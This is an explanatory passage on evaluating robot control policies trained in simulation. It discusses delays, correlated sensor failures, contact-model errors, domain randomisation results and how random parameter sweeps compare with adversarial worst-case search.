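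The measurements help set the range of shifts to test. At 60 commands a second, 83 milliseconds is about five control steps, and an error of 0.020 radians at a joint moves a hand half a metre away by about 10 millimetres. A test that stopped at one step of delay would have fallen far short of this machine's delay. The longest delay in the same team's Hopper tests was 16 milliseconds, though a different robot might have faster electronics.

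However, Chen and colleagues report no success rates for the policy on the real robot, so nobody can compare its simulated performance at the second level with its real performance. The simulated score also measures imitation rather than success. Li and colleagues found that a related measure, the error in reproducing a demonstrator's actions on held-out recordings, predicted real success poorly, with an average correlation of 0.308.

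A single measured value also doesn't show how an error or delay varies over time. If the arm lags behind its commands whenever it moves quickly, the error keeps the same sign throughout a movement and acts more like a constant bias than like independent noise at every step. A delay that averages 83 milliseconds might usually be 60 and occasionally 200. A tester could reproduce such patterns by playing back the recorded errors and delays instead of drawing independent random values of the same size.

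### What a list of parameters leaves out

Every point in a friction sweep uses the same model of how surfaces touch, so an error in that model affects the whole sweep. Li and colleagues found that one of their simulator's standard methods for calculating contact let objects pass through one another during grasping, and they had to switch to another method. Varying mass or friction would not have revealed this problem. They also restricted their tasks largely to rigid objects, which are easier to simulate.

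Real performance is harder to predict from simulation when the objects are soft. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), robots packed soft toys and routed ropes. Simulated and real success rates usually rose and fell together during training, but the two rates differed for one policy on each task. The paper attributes this to remaining errors in appearance and physics and to having only 16 to 27 episodes per saved policy.

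Testers often represent a worn motor by multiplying its strength by 0.8. But a worn gearbox can also develop slack, so the joint doesn't move for the first degree or so after the motor changes direction. Reducing the motor's strength doesn't reproduce this slack, which matters for a balancing robot because it constantly reverses its motors.

In the Real-World RL Suite, sensor readings fail independently, but on a real robot they can fail together, for example because they share a loose cable. If three readings each have a 1 per cent chance of being missing, all three are missing one time in a million when the failures are independent, but one time in a hundred when the cable causes them. A policy that copes with one missing reading by relying on the other two would pass the simulated test and fail on the robot.

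Li and colleagues planned to test five shifts, which did not include the colour of the robot's arm. They noticed its effect because their simulated arm initially had the wrong colours. An engineer who tested Octo-Base only on those five shifts would have missed a change that could reduce its success to zero.

Developers can randomise a benchmark's published parameters in training. Chen and colleagues' randomised version of SAC, for example, trained on the same three quantities that their main Hopper grid varies. It did best under delays, which suggests that robustness can carry over to other shifts, though it doesn't always.

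Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to reach for a target. They randomised the colours and textures of the scene but kept the camera still. Fetch agents that also received joint readings reached 99.7 per cent of targets with the simulator's standard appearance, and 99.5 per cent when a yellow ball was added alongside the red target. When the camera was moved by 20 centimetres, they reached only 15.3 per cent. A benchmark can guard against this kind of failure by withholding whole factors from developers, as well as particular values. Whiteson and colleagues' secret test environments, described earlier, used a similar approach.

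### When a simpler test is still a shift

A policy trained on randomised scenes can do worse on plain ones. Dai and colleagues found this with their randomised Jaco agents that had no joint readings and had to work out the arm's position from the camera image. These agents succeeded almost every time on randomised scenes but only 65 per cent of the time on the simulator's plain ones. The other three groups of randomised agents scored at least 98 per cent on plain scenes.

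Dai and colleagues had changed the colours and textures at every time step, so they also trained agents in a version that changed them only at the start of each episode. The same gap appeared, which rules out flickering as the cause. Perhaps the random colours made the parts of the arm easy to tell apart and the agents came to depend on those differences, whereas the plain Jaco arm looks nearly uniform.

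Agents trained on the plain scene without joint readings scored 99.5 per cent, so the scene was unfamiliar rather than inherently too hard. An engineer therefore can't assume that success in a harsh simulation will carry over to a real robot in calm conditions. The tests should include the robot's ordinary operating conditions, even when they look easier than anything in training.

### Random sweeps and worst-case search

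Real conditions will rarely match a grid point exactly, so a tester has to decide how to test the settings between points. In a random sweep, the tester draws settings from a distribution and reports the average return or failure rate. If the distribution resembles the conditions the robot will meet, the average directly estimates its performance there. The tester can also run every policy on the same draws, which makes comparisons fair.

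Random sweeps are poor at finding rare failures. If a policy makes the robot fall in one setting out of a thousand, 1,000 random draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 draws. For a robot that works near people, a rare fall may matter more than average performance.

An adversarial search looks for such failures deliberately. One of Chen and colleagues' tests alters the sensor readings at each step, within a fixed limit, to change the policy's action as much as possible. Suppose an action is a weighted sum of Hopper's 11 readings, with weights of equal size. Random errors partly cancel, but an adversary can choose all 11 errors to change the action in the same direction. The total change is then √33, or about 5.7, times the typical change from uniform noise with the same limit. An adversarial limit of 0.02 is therefore comparable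 to random noise within ±0.115. The adversary can also keep changing the action in the same direction from one step to the next.

Few real sensors fail in such a coordinated way, so a fall under this attack is weak evidence of how often the robot will fall. Worst-case search is better justified for finding bad combinations of fixed physical parameters, such as a heavy load with a weak motor and a slippery floor. A robot could encounter any of these combinations, provided that the parameter limits come from measurements.

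A search can also turn up faults in the simulator, such as objects that pass through each other, because it favours whatever lowers the return. Rerunning a failure in a second physics engine is a useful check before trying it on hardware. Li and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation in another simulator and again found a good correlation with the real robot. If a search finds nothing, the policy may still have a weakness, because the search may have stopped too early or looked in the wrong region.

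A tester can use the two methods together. A search tailored to one policy looks for the conditions hardest for that policy, so the worst returns found for different policies aren't directly comparable. To compare them, the tester can collect the conditions in which each policy failed and run every policy on the full set. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest using failures of weaker agents to evaluate stronger ones. The tester can then estimate average performance from the random sweep, but not from the collected failures, because the search selected those for poor performance.
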